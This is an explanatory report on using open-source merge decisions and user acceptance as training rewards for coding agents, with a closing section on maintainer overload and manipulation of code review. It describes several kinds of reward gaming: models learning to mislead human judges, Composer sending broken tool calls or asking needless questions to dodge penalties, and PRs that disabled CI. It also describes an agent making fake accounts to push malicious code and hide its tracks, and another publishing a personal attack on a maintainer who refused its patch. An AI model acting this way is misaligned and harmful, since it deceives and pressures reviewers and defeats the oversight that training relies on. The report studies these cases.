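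Rejected pull requests need even more filtering, since only about a third of those in Peralta and colleagues' sample showed a clear failure by the agent. Dropping the rest would also change the mix of examples, because projects that explain their decisions may differ from those that do not. A company could instead keep the unexplained rejections as unlabeled data.

Comparing changes within the same repository would remove much of the effect of that repository's history with agents. Qi and colleagues recommend this for research that uses merges to measure quality, but only 74 repositories in their study had both merged and refused performance fixes. Including a broader range of tasks would supply more examples, but the company would have to account for changes being easier to get merged for some tasks than for others.

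Checking for later repairs means waiting. Half of the repairs that *Who Finishes the Job?* found within 30 days came in the first week, so even a short wait would catch some bad merges. The absence of a repair is much weaker evidence that a change is good, because nobody may be using the affected feature, or nobody may have tried the input that makes it fail.

Developers can also directly test measurable claims about a change. Qi and colleagues' simpler method took at most 30 minutes of computing time per fix and needed no further judgment from the maintainer. It would not have caught most of the unmentioned changes in behavior, which the researchers found only by generating new tests for the changed lines.

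## Training runs that rewarded human acceptance

A few experiments and commercial training runs show what happens when a developer trains a model to win people's approval, which merge records from real projects do not show. In one controlled experiment, this training made the model's wrong programs more convincing to the people who judged them. Companies that rewarded models for users' acceptance improved their products, but one agent also learned to avoid being judged on tasks it would probably fail.

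### Wrong programs that look right

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate reference solutions to difficult programming problems. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems, rewarding it for passing each problem's two easiest tests because no large enough set of human ratings existed.

Ten students with Python experience judged programs from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. The sample covered 250 problems, and no student saw the same problem twice. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict.

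The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6% of the programs it wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote after.

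The students put at least as much effort into the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The error rate rose for nine of the ten students, but with so few students the result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

The students' explanations suggest how the model misled them. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, though the model had never seen them. One such program passed four tests and left the student fully confident, but it passed only 26.8% of the problem's complete test set. Programs written after training also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

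The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on their own simple tests instead of following the code. A reviewer like METR's might have rejected such code for its style without finding the bug, but Wen and colleagues asked only whether the program was correct.

The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for training on merge decisions. The programs were self-contained exercises, not changes to a project that the evaluators knew. The model was also small, and it never received a human verdict during training. It learned to exploit two weak tests, and the same methods also misled people, probably because the students' tests missed similar errors.

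When Wen and colleagues used a stricter reward, given only to programs that passed every test, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. A method that examines the model's internal activity did little better than chance at detecting the misleading programs, though it had almost perfectly identified sabotaged code from a deliberately corrupted model.

### A failed replication of a related experiment

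Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Approval again rose, but accuracy did not. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged both experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the code and rerunning one version of the story task.

Chandna and colleagues found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model scored the answers without access to the story. A model trained this way can learn to write answers that sound right, but it can hardly learn to answer correctly. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the gaming disappeared.

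The missing text does not fully explain the original result. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the change of model or other adjustments also mattered. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers told them that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators often have limited information too.

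Chandna and colleagues found related problems in the programming model's setup, though they did not retrain the model. About 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions were cut off, and programs were limited to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read.

These flaws are less severe than those in the story task because most of the programming problems were complete. Training on all the tests also improved correctness, so if those runs had the same limits, the model could still learn to write better programs. The programming result credibly shows that such gaming can happen, but the 18-point rise is a poor estimate of how much to expect elsewhere. No repeat of the programming study with human evaluators appears to be public.

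Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and inserts it if the programmer presses the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of this data.

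Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average:

```
0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by making a suggestion if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and by making none if it is below. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

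The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Programmers were interrupted far less often, which is a real improvement, but this does not show that the model's code got better.

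An agent rewarded for its merge rate could likewise raise that rate by skipping hard issues. A project might welcome fewer bad pull requests, but a company that saw only the merge rate could wrongly conclude that the agent had become better at coding.

GitHub found a different weakness in acceptance rates. According to its *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. A later version scored 20% higher on that measure and 12% higher on acceptance rate.

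Replacing users' verdicts with other rewards did not end reward gaming. GitHub trained this version to write relevant and helpful code that fit the project's style, but an early attempt learned to pad its suggestions with comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Acceptance figures can also change without any change to the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that, with the same model, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing them ones they had already ignored. Microsoft's developers trained the model with an LLM grader's verdicts as the reward and used user responses only to compare finished versions.

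A rejection can be just as hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of Tab-style training that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends longer than that reading a good suggestion would count as rejecting it.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it again.

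In a comparison on live users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may have pleased some users. The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues report no margins of error.

During this training, Composer found two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

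Broken calls probably became more common because ordinary attempts at hard tasks often failed and earned negative rewards, which made those attempts less likely. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they had no direct effect on the model and never earned a negative reward. Broken calls therefore took up a growing share of what the model did on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

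The second way was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not lose reward for code it did not write. In a hypothetical scoring scheme, a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question earns more, even if the user's request was clear.

With these invented numbers, editing is the better choice again once the chance of a good edit exceeds 50%. Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in Cursor's actual reward kept the incentive from ever reversing. Composer's rate of editing would have kept falling steeply, but they noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stop it.

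Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which trained Tab to interrupt less. That suits Tab because its users often don't want a suggestion, but under the same rule Composer learned to avoid work that users had asked for.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from collecting data to calculating the reward can have a flaw, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and no other signal reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get something done, so they react when the agent does not do it, and their reactions help developers find the flaw in the training system that the model exploited.

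Real use may also remove the signs of simulation that models exploit. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says models sometimes recognized that an environment was simulated and tried tricks to raise their reward.

Composer's own hacks only partly support this argument, because users' dissatisfaction helps only if the reward includes it. In both hacks, users could see that they had received an error or a question instead of an edit, but Cursor's reward did not count the broken calls and favored questions over risky edits. Cursor found the problem with the questions by monitoring the agent's behavior.

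Jackson and colleagues note that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that surfaces a month later would not affect that feedback. The misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment had faults like this, which people did not notice at the time. Feedback from real users therefore makes it difficult to sustain cheating that they can see, but offers much less protection when the cheating is hidden.

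Cursor still uses tests as well as user feedback to train its models. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, including some in which the agent rebuilds a deleted feature and tests determine the reward.

### Training on engineers' replies

The Qwen Team used human reactions more cautiously, by training on a fixed set of past conversations. A language model had labeled senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant as positive, neutral or negative. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the team did not train a reward model on these labels because it expected a stronger model to exploit the difference between the reward model's scores and what users want.

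The team compared three ways of learning from the records:

- *Plain imitation* copies all the assistant's responses equally.
- *Weighted imitation* copies responses that drew positive replies slightly more strongly (a weight of 1.2) and those that drew negative replies slightly less (0.8).
- *Span-KTO* makes responses with positive replies more likely and those with negative replies less likely, and imitates the neutral ones.

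Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On Aone-bench, a private benchmark of software tasks, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation, which copies the same records without the labels. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 59.8% and 54.2%. These differences measure what the engineers' reactions added, not the total improvement over the model before training.

Discarding disliked responses lowered scores. Across three versions of SWE-bench, weighted imitation averaged 44.4% when it slightly reduced the weight of disliked responses and 37.2% when it ignored them completely. Plain imitation averaged 41.8%. An engineer may object to one step in an otherwise competent response, and a refused pull request may also be mostly sound. A company that deletes every refused pull request from its training data may therefore lose useful examples.

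The experiment shows that people's reactions contain useful information, but it was a weak test of gaming because the model could not try different ways of pleasing engineers and repeat the ones that worked. The Qwen Team considers user feedback relatively robust because it reflects whether the work was useful, but testing that claim would require training on fresh reactions.

### Imitating merged pull requests

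Some training methods use merged code without asking anyone to judge the model's own work. For *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub. They discarded several overlapping groups, which included unmerged pull requests (24.5%), suspected bot activity (25.1%) and changes without relevant source code (38.1%). About 2 million remained after further limits on size and on the number from any one project.

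Zhu and colleagues gave the model the description of each change, the text of any linked issue and the original code, and trained it to reproduce the merged edit. The resulting system solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than a comparison model. They also trained it on about 75,000 examples of finding the right files and writing fixes, so the merged pull requests may account for only part of the gain.

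This method uses merge decisions only to select training examples. The model cannot learn to persuade reviewers by trial and error, because it never submits anything. It can still learn mistakes from changes that maintainers merged. It is trained on no rejected changes, so it gets little information about what makes a change unacceptable.

SWE-RL comes closer to rewarding merged code. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), it rewards patches for their similarity to the fix that the project merged, instead of running the tests. This takes little compute, but it compares only the text of the patches, not their behavior.

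Django's username fix, which replaced `$` with `\Z`, shows how a text comparison can score a broken patch above a working one. A patch that used a lowercase `\z` would look almost identical but break the check, because Python at the time did not recognize `\z`. Grosse's original proposal worked, but it also replaced `^` with `\A`, which did not change the behavior. A simple text comparison would probably score the broken patch slightly higher than Grosse's, but a maintainer who ran both would not.

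### Predicting which code people keep

The published work closest to training on merge decisions is *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenHands, which develops an open coding agent. The researchers trained a "critic", a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeded. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each covering one user request and the work that followed. They could link only 6% of the segments to a pull request's outcome.

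They also measured code survival, the share of a segment's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged change. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the user asks for a correction, and a later segment replaces 40 of them before the change is merged. A merge label marks both segments as successes, but the first segment's code survival is only 0.6. Code survival was available for only 4% of segments.

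The table shows how well critics ranked successful work above unsuccessful work, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The behavior labels are a language model's answers to 24 questions about each segment, such as whether the agent skipped testing or misunderstood the user.

| What the critic learned from | Predicting merges | Predicting code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Test results on benchmark tasks | 0.48 | 0.45 |
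| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and behavior labels | 0.58 | 0.69 |

A critic trained only on test results was no better than chance at predicting what people would merge or keep. Critics trained on real outcomes did better but still made many mistakes. Wang and colleagues prefer code survival because of the difference between 0.69 and 0.58. The evidence for that preference is modest, because these critics were predicting different things and the two signals were almost equal without the behavior labels.

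Merge labels alone were also of little use for choosing patches. Wang and colleagues had critics pick one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench task where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Random selection found a passing patch 57.9% of the time, and a critic trained only on merge labels did so 57.1% of the time. Adding the behavior labels, which describe what the agent did, raised this to 72.1%, close to the 73.8% for a critic trained on code survival and the same behavior labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from the behavior labels.

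Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely. It solved 252 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 233 before fine-tuning and 231 after fine-tuning on random segments. The gain of 19 tasks over the original model is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. When a critic chose the segments instead, the model solved 239.

These experiments put little optimization pressure on the human signal. Wang and colleagues suggest using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but warn that relying on its scores alone could lead to reward hacking.

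### What a merge-based reward would need

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a training run that used live merge decisions on its own model's pull requests as the reward. Companies may have tried this privately. Cursor's runs give an idea of the practical differences:

| | Tab | Composer | Merge decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | One suggested edit | A reply or edit by the agent | A whole pull request |
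| Amount of data | Over 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle | 932,791 agent PRs in AIDev, from five agents |
| Wait for a verdict | Seconds | Usually under an hour | Minutes to weeks |

Xiaomi's MiMo model made about 25,000 attempts in each training step. At that rate, all the pull requests in AIDev would be enough for 37 steps. Reviewing one step's patches at half an hour each would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. A company could use smaller steps, but Jackson and colleagues found that live feedback is noisy and needs large batches.

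Common training methods also compare several attempts at the same task, but a project can merge only one fix for a bug. If an agent submitted 16 good fixes, the maintainer would close 15 as duplicates, and the training program would count those 15 as failures. The agent's developer would need a method that learns from single attempts, as Tab's does.

Cursor keeps its training cycles short so that the model learns from its own recent behavior rather than an older version's. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. If a maintainer took a week to decide on a pull request, Cursor could have produced 33 newer versions by then at its usual pace.

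Waiting for every verdict would slow down training, but training on verdicts as they arrived would skew the model toward the least careful reviews, because the fastest merges include simple changes and changes that operators merge for their own agents.

Credit assignment, or working out which actions earned the reward, is difficult when the reward is a single merge decision. An agent may take hundreds of steps to produce a pull request, and a developer can't tell from the decision alone which of them helped. Cursor faced a similar problem with long tasks in Composer 2.5. When the agent made a particular mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, the training program inserted a hint at that point and taught the model to behave as it would have with the hint. A maintainer's comment on a specific line could perhaps serve as a hint, but most merged agent PRs have no such comments.

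The reward would also have to separate the agent's work from the project's habits, which mattered a great deal in Qi and colleagues' data. One way is to subtract the repository's usual merge rate from the reward. A merge would then earn 0.67 in a project that merges 33% of agent PRs but only 0.16 in one that merges 84%, so the model would get little credit for work in projects that accept almost everything. The subtraction would not correct for a reviewer's edits or for a refusal caused by a change of plans.

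**Unanswered pull requests.** Some pull requests never get a decision from a human. If the developer left them out of training, an agent could benefit from being ignored, just as Composer benefited from broken tool calls. When it could not solve a problem, it might learn to submit huge or confusing changes that nobody would finish reviewing. Counting every unanswered pull request as a failure would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize good work that maintainers were too busy to answer.

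In reinforcement learning, a model has to try different things, and many of them fail. A Cursor user can dismiss a bad suggestion in a second, but a maintainer may need half an hour to find out that a patch is wrong. Cursor's users chose its product, whereas open-source maintainers may have no relationship with the company whose agent opens a pull request. The company would need the maintainers' agreement, and would probably have to pay them for reviews that mainly benefit its model.

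Private copies of projects, like those METR used, would avoid some of these problems. Maintainers could judge several fixes for the same bug separately, and any bad patch they accepted would never reach users. But the company would have to pay for every verdict, and it would lose the main advantage of using merge decisions as a reward, which is that maintainers already make them as part of their work.

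## Maintainers' accounts and cases of pressure on review

In 2026, several maintainers wrote that they could no longer review every pull request as they used to. That year, agents also pressured individual maintainers, in one case by using fake accounts to promote malicious code.

### More pull requests than maintainers can review

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026), one of the project's maintainers, describes the increase in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. From June to October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb believes most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review.

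Opening a pull request used to take substantial effort, which Lamb considered evidence of the author's commitment. That effort also limited the number of pull requests. Agents have removed most of the effort of writing a change, but a reviewer still has to understand the change and the system around it. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026) reports receiving three AI-written pull requests for the same DataFusion problem in one day. He had to work out whether anyone had checked them, although he could have given the problem to an agent himself.

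DataFusion changed its rules in response:

- Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers more readily close pull requests from very prolific authors who ignore review comments or paste in an agent's replies.
- CI runs on the contributor's GitHub allowance instead of the project's. Test jobs had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start, and the change cut CI times back to minutes.

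Lamb also started rechecking pull requests that others had approved, because some maintainers seemed to rely entirely on an agent's approval. His requests for changes sometimes improved the code considerably. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before the project merged it.

In another example, several authors had each added a special case for one kind of database query, and each patch caused new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting such patches and began a general redesign. A reviewer judging any one of these patches alone might have accepted it, because the pattern became clear only across the series.

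### How overload changes a verdict

A maintainer with too many pull requests can spend less time on each or leave some unread, and the two choices affect merge decisions differently. In the earlier worked example, the invented reviewers had 1,000 patches, 400 of them good, and they have the same number here. With half an hour per patch, they accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, as before. Suppose that with six minutes per patch, they accept 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

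| Approach | Hours | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Good share of accepted patches | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything carefully | 500 | 272 | 60 | 82% | 0.58 |
| Review a random fifth carefully, close the rest unread | 100 | 54 | 12 | 82% | 0.12 |
| Review everything quickly | 100 | 240 | 180 | 57% | 0.30 |

Hurried reviews make merges a less reliable sign of good code. Closing patches unread leaves merges as reliable as before but makes refusals nearly meaningless, because 800 of the 934 refusals would have happened whatever the code looked like. A company that trained on all the verdicts would get a very weak signal. If it could remove the unread patches, the remaining verdicts would be as informative as under careful review, but maintainers rarely record which patches they read.

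Maintainers are selective about which pull requests they read. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) gives priority to pull requests from people who use the software, previous contributors and established GitHub accounts, and to those that other contributors have approved. Lamb used to give newcomers priority, and he acknowledges that they will now find it harder to build a track record.

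This is a sensible way to use limited time, since users know which changes are useful and have a reason to get them right. But if agents were rewarded for merges, an agent working for a trusted contributor would get more reward than the same agent submitting an identical patch for a stranger.

Saucer looks for signs of effort instead. He treats a pull request with a single commit as a likely sign of unchecked agent output, and prefers a visible history of corrections and a description in the author's own words. He makes an exception on descriptions for people with write access, whom he already trusts. These signs may work well now, but an agent trained on merge decisions could learn to produce them without the effort, which would be causal Goodhart. For example, it could split its work into several commits and add a few invented corrections.

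### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Programmers call low-quality AI-generated contributions "AI slop". For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with that or a similar term in their titles or labels. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 from 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number was at most five until mid-2025 and reached 342 in May 2026.

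Projects had merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. The sample contains only pull requests that someone had already called slop, so the low merge rate does not show that maintainers reject nearly all AI-written code. The search missed projects that use other words or close such pull requests without labeling them, so the true number of these pull requests is higher than 1,786.

The flagged pull requests were similar in size to ordinary ones, with medians of one commit and two changed files, the same as in the large 2014 study of human pull requests. Half of the flagged pull requests that weren't merged were closed within about six and a half hours.

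The table lists maintainers' most common reasons for flagging or closing the 1,779 pull requests that were still available when the researchers read them. It also includes two reasons that tests could help check. A pull request can have several reasons.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
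| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The change had no apparent value | 92 |
| It broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| It did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| The build failed | 42 |

The study's abstract says that most of the pull requests were closed or flagged without a reason, but the share in the table is about a quarter. Many of these pull requests come from two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the command-line toolkit Click. In the other projects, the share is about a tenth.

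Maintainers said a pull request looked AI-generated almost twice as often as they said it failed to fix the problem. They may have been right about who wrote the code, and only 4.1% of the authors protested. But a model trained on these refusals would learn more about making pull requests look human-written than about fixing bugs.

In some of the refusals, maintainers did catch problems that a test result would miss. Raskin and colleagues cite one pull request that edited the project's automatic workflow and another that removed the CI configuration, both to make the build pass. A grader that looked only for a passing build could have accepted both, but maintainers saw the changes in the diff.

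### Projects that turn outside code away

According to Raskin and colleagues, GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of pull requests a user may have open, or switch off pull requests entirely. Some projects also require an existing member to vouch for a new contributor. Codeberg, another code-hosting site, has banned contributions generated by language models.

A few projects have stopped accepting outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Its maintainers still learn about the bug or the requested feature, but they never judge the submitted code. The drawing software tldraw also refuses outside pull requests.

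Other maintainers use agents of their own. Vercel, a web-hosting company, had almost 800 open pull requests in its AI SDK project by late June 2026. It set up agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. Four weeks later, Vercel claimed that these agents wrote 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, said in a video quoted in MacManus's article that the team comes to trust an agent configuration with a good record of fixing a certain kind of bug.

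If many projects follow Flue's example, a growing share of merge decisions will come from teams judging agents they configured themselves, and those decisions are no more independent than an operator's merges. An outside company would get fewer independent judgments of its own agent, and none from a project like Flue.

### Better patches and AI-assisted review

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has had a better experience. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) recalls that the early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the project treated symptoms and were not worth merging. Over the past year, the patches have gone from wrong to roughly right. They usually come from users who ran into a real problem, so he learns something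 useful even from a flawed patch.

De Icaza still finds that agents often take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the library. Before reading a patch closely, he runs AI review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI on it. These tools regularly find design flaws and compatibility problems that would take him hours to trace. He sends the findings to the contributor, or repairs the patch himself if the contributor has disappeared.

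De Icaza's experience suggests that the imbalance between writing and reviewing can shrink if AI also makes review less work. His experience differs from DataFusion's partly because he hears mostly from SwiftTerm's users, whereas Lamb describes accounts that send changes to dozens of projects. De Icaza uses AI review to decide what to look at and then makes the decision himself. The risk is that maintainers will let AI review replace their own judgment, as the DataFusion maintainers who relied on an agent's approval did.

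De Icaza also submitted a small, tested bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot refused it under its AI rules. He argues that such rules penalize honest contributors, because those who don't disclose their tools can still get their code merged. Only 13.9% of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study disclosed AI use from the start. Large projects have good reasons for these rules, as de Icaza accepts, but a model rewarded for merges under them could learn to conceal that an AI wrote its code.

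### Fake accounts and a malicious pull request

The most serious of these cases occurred during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning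 is fair."

The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. AISI discovered the agent's actions separately on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases it had been avoided only narrowly, through human vigilance.

The agent sought approval for the code as a step toward solving the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or rewarded it for a merge. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve as intended, which may have encouraged the agent to look for other ways to solve it. A model trained directly on merge decisions would have a more constant reason to influence reviewers, though most of its tasks would not require malicious code.

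Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. These actions varied in severity, and only one sequence involved the attempt to get malicious code merged, so the figure does not measure how often the model attacks maintainers.

The model may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulation and adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in every replay, although when asked separately it usually acknowledged that this would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25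 replays.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that researchers were testing it. A developer therefore has to watch what a model does when deception would help it finish a task, rather than rely on asking whether it would deceive a reviewer.

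### A refused patch and a public attack

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded by linking to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal, both unrelated to the quality of the agent's patch. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside to help new programmers learn. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than writing the code would have taken.

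The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine to be worth making, so they would not have merged the code anyway. A record of the original decision would still be a poor training example, because it shows a refusal without the technical reason, which they found only afterward. If a beginner had submitted the same patch first, the maintainers might have merged it before discussing whether the improvement was worthwhile.

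The attack did not get the patch merged, but Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. Maintainers who expect such attacks may be more reluctant to refuse a change, or may stop explaining their refusals.

It was unclear at first how much of this the agent had done by itself. Shambaugh thought a person might have told it to write the post or to retaliate against critics. The agent's operator later came forward. Whoever had the idea, the agent made a personal attack easy to produce, and a maintainer who refuses many agents' pull requests could face many such attacks.

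### Human precedents

People manipulated code review before agents did. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in xz Utils, compression tools used across Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful changes for about two years. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the original maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and later put the backdoor into two releases.

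Freund found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. Most widely used Linux versions did not yet include the affected releases. Neither review nor tests had stopped the backdoor, because the attacker had gained the authority to approve changes. The fake complaints resemble the pressure in AISI's case, but the attacker's years of useful work made this attack much harder to recognize. Under Lamb's priorities, Jia Tan would have counted as a trusted earlier contributor.

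In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested code review by sending Linux kernel maintainers a few patches under false names. Each patch seemed to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a security flaw. They revealed the experiment in a paper intended for a 2021 conference, but later withdrew the paper. They said they had stepped in before any flawed patch could be merged, and concluded that maintainers could easily miss such flaws.

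The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board conducted its own investigation in 2021 and reached a different conclusion: maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch. The experiment included too few patches to show how often a hidden flaw would get through review.

Maintainers also accepted patches that contained honest mistakes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, stopped accepting the university's contributions in April 2021 after another group of doubtful patches arrived. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 changes accepted earlier from the university. Most were correct, but 39 still needed fixing.

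### How review adapts

Most of these episodes changed how people reviewed code. DataFusion limited open pull requests, Lamb began to recheck approvals, and the kernel developers re-reviewed code they had already merged. A fixed test suite would not have changed in response, and no test of the code would reveal that several new accounts were supporting the same change.

Developers can also repair tests, but a maintainer can often act on a suspicion immediately. That suspicion may be wrong, and the resulting rules also affect honest contributors. For example, a cap on open pull requests limits a careful newcomer as much as an unsupervised agent. In early December, Lamb reported that DataFusion's number of open pull requests was still rising.

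When maintainers change their rules, old merge records also become less useful for training. DataFusion might have closed a pull request in November because its author had sent too many others, even though it would have reviewed the same pull request in the spring of 2026. Training a model on both decisions would give similar code opposite labels. The model's developer would need to know when each rule changed, or use only recent decisions.

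Case reports cannot show how often review fails. DataFusion and SwiftTerm attracted attention because their maintainers wrote about them, and projects without such problems have little reason to publish. The record of manipulation has a more serious gap, because a successful attempt that nobody has noticed would appear in the data as an ordinary merge. People hear about an attempt when a maintainer refuses it, someone discovers it later or the person responsible reveals it.
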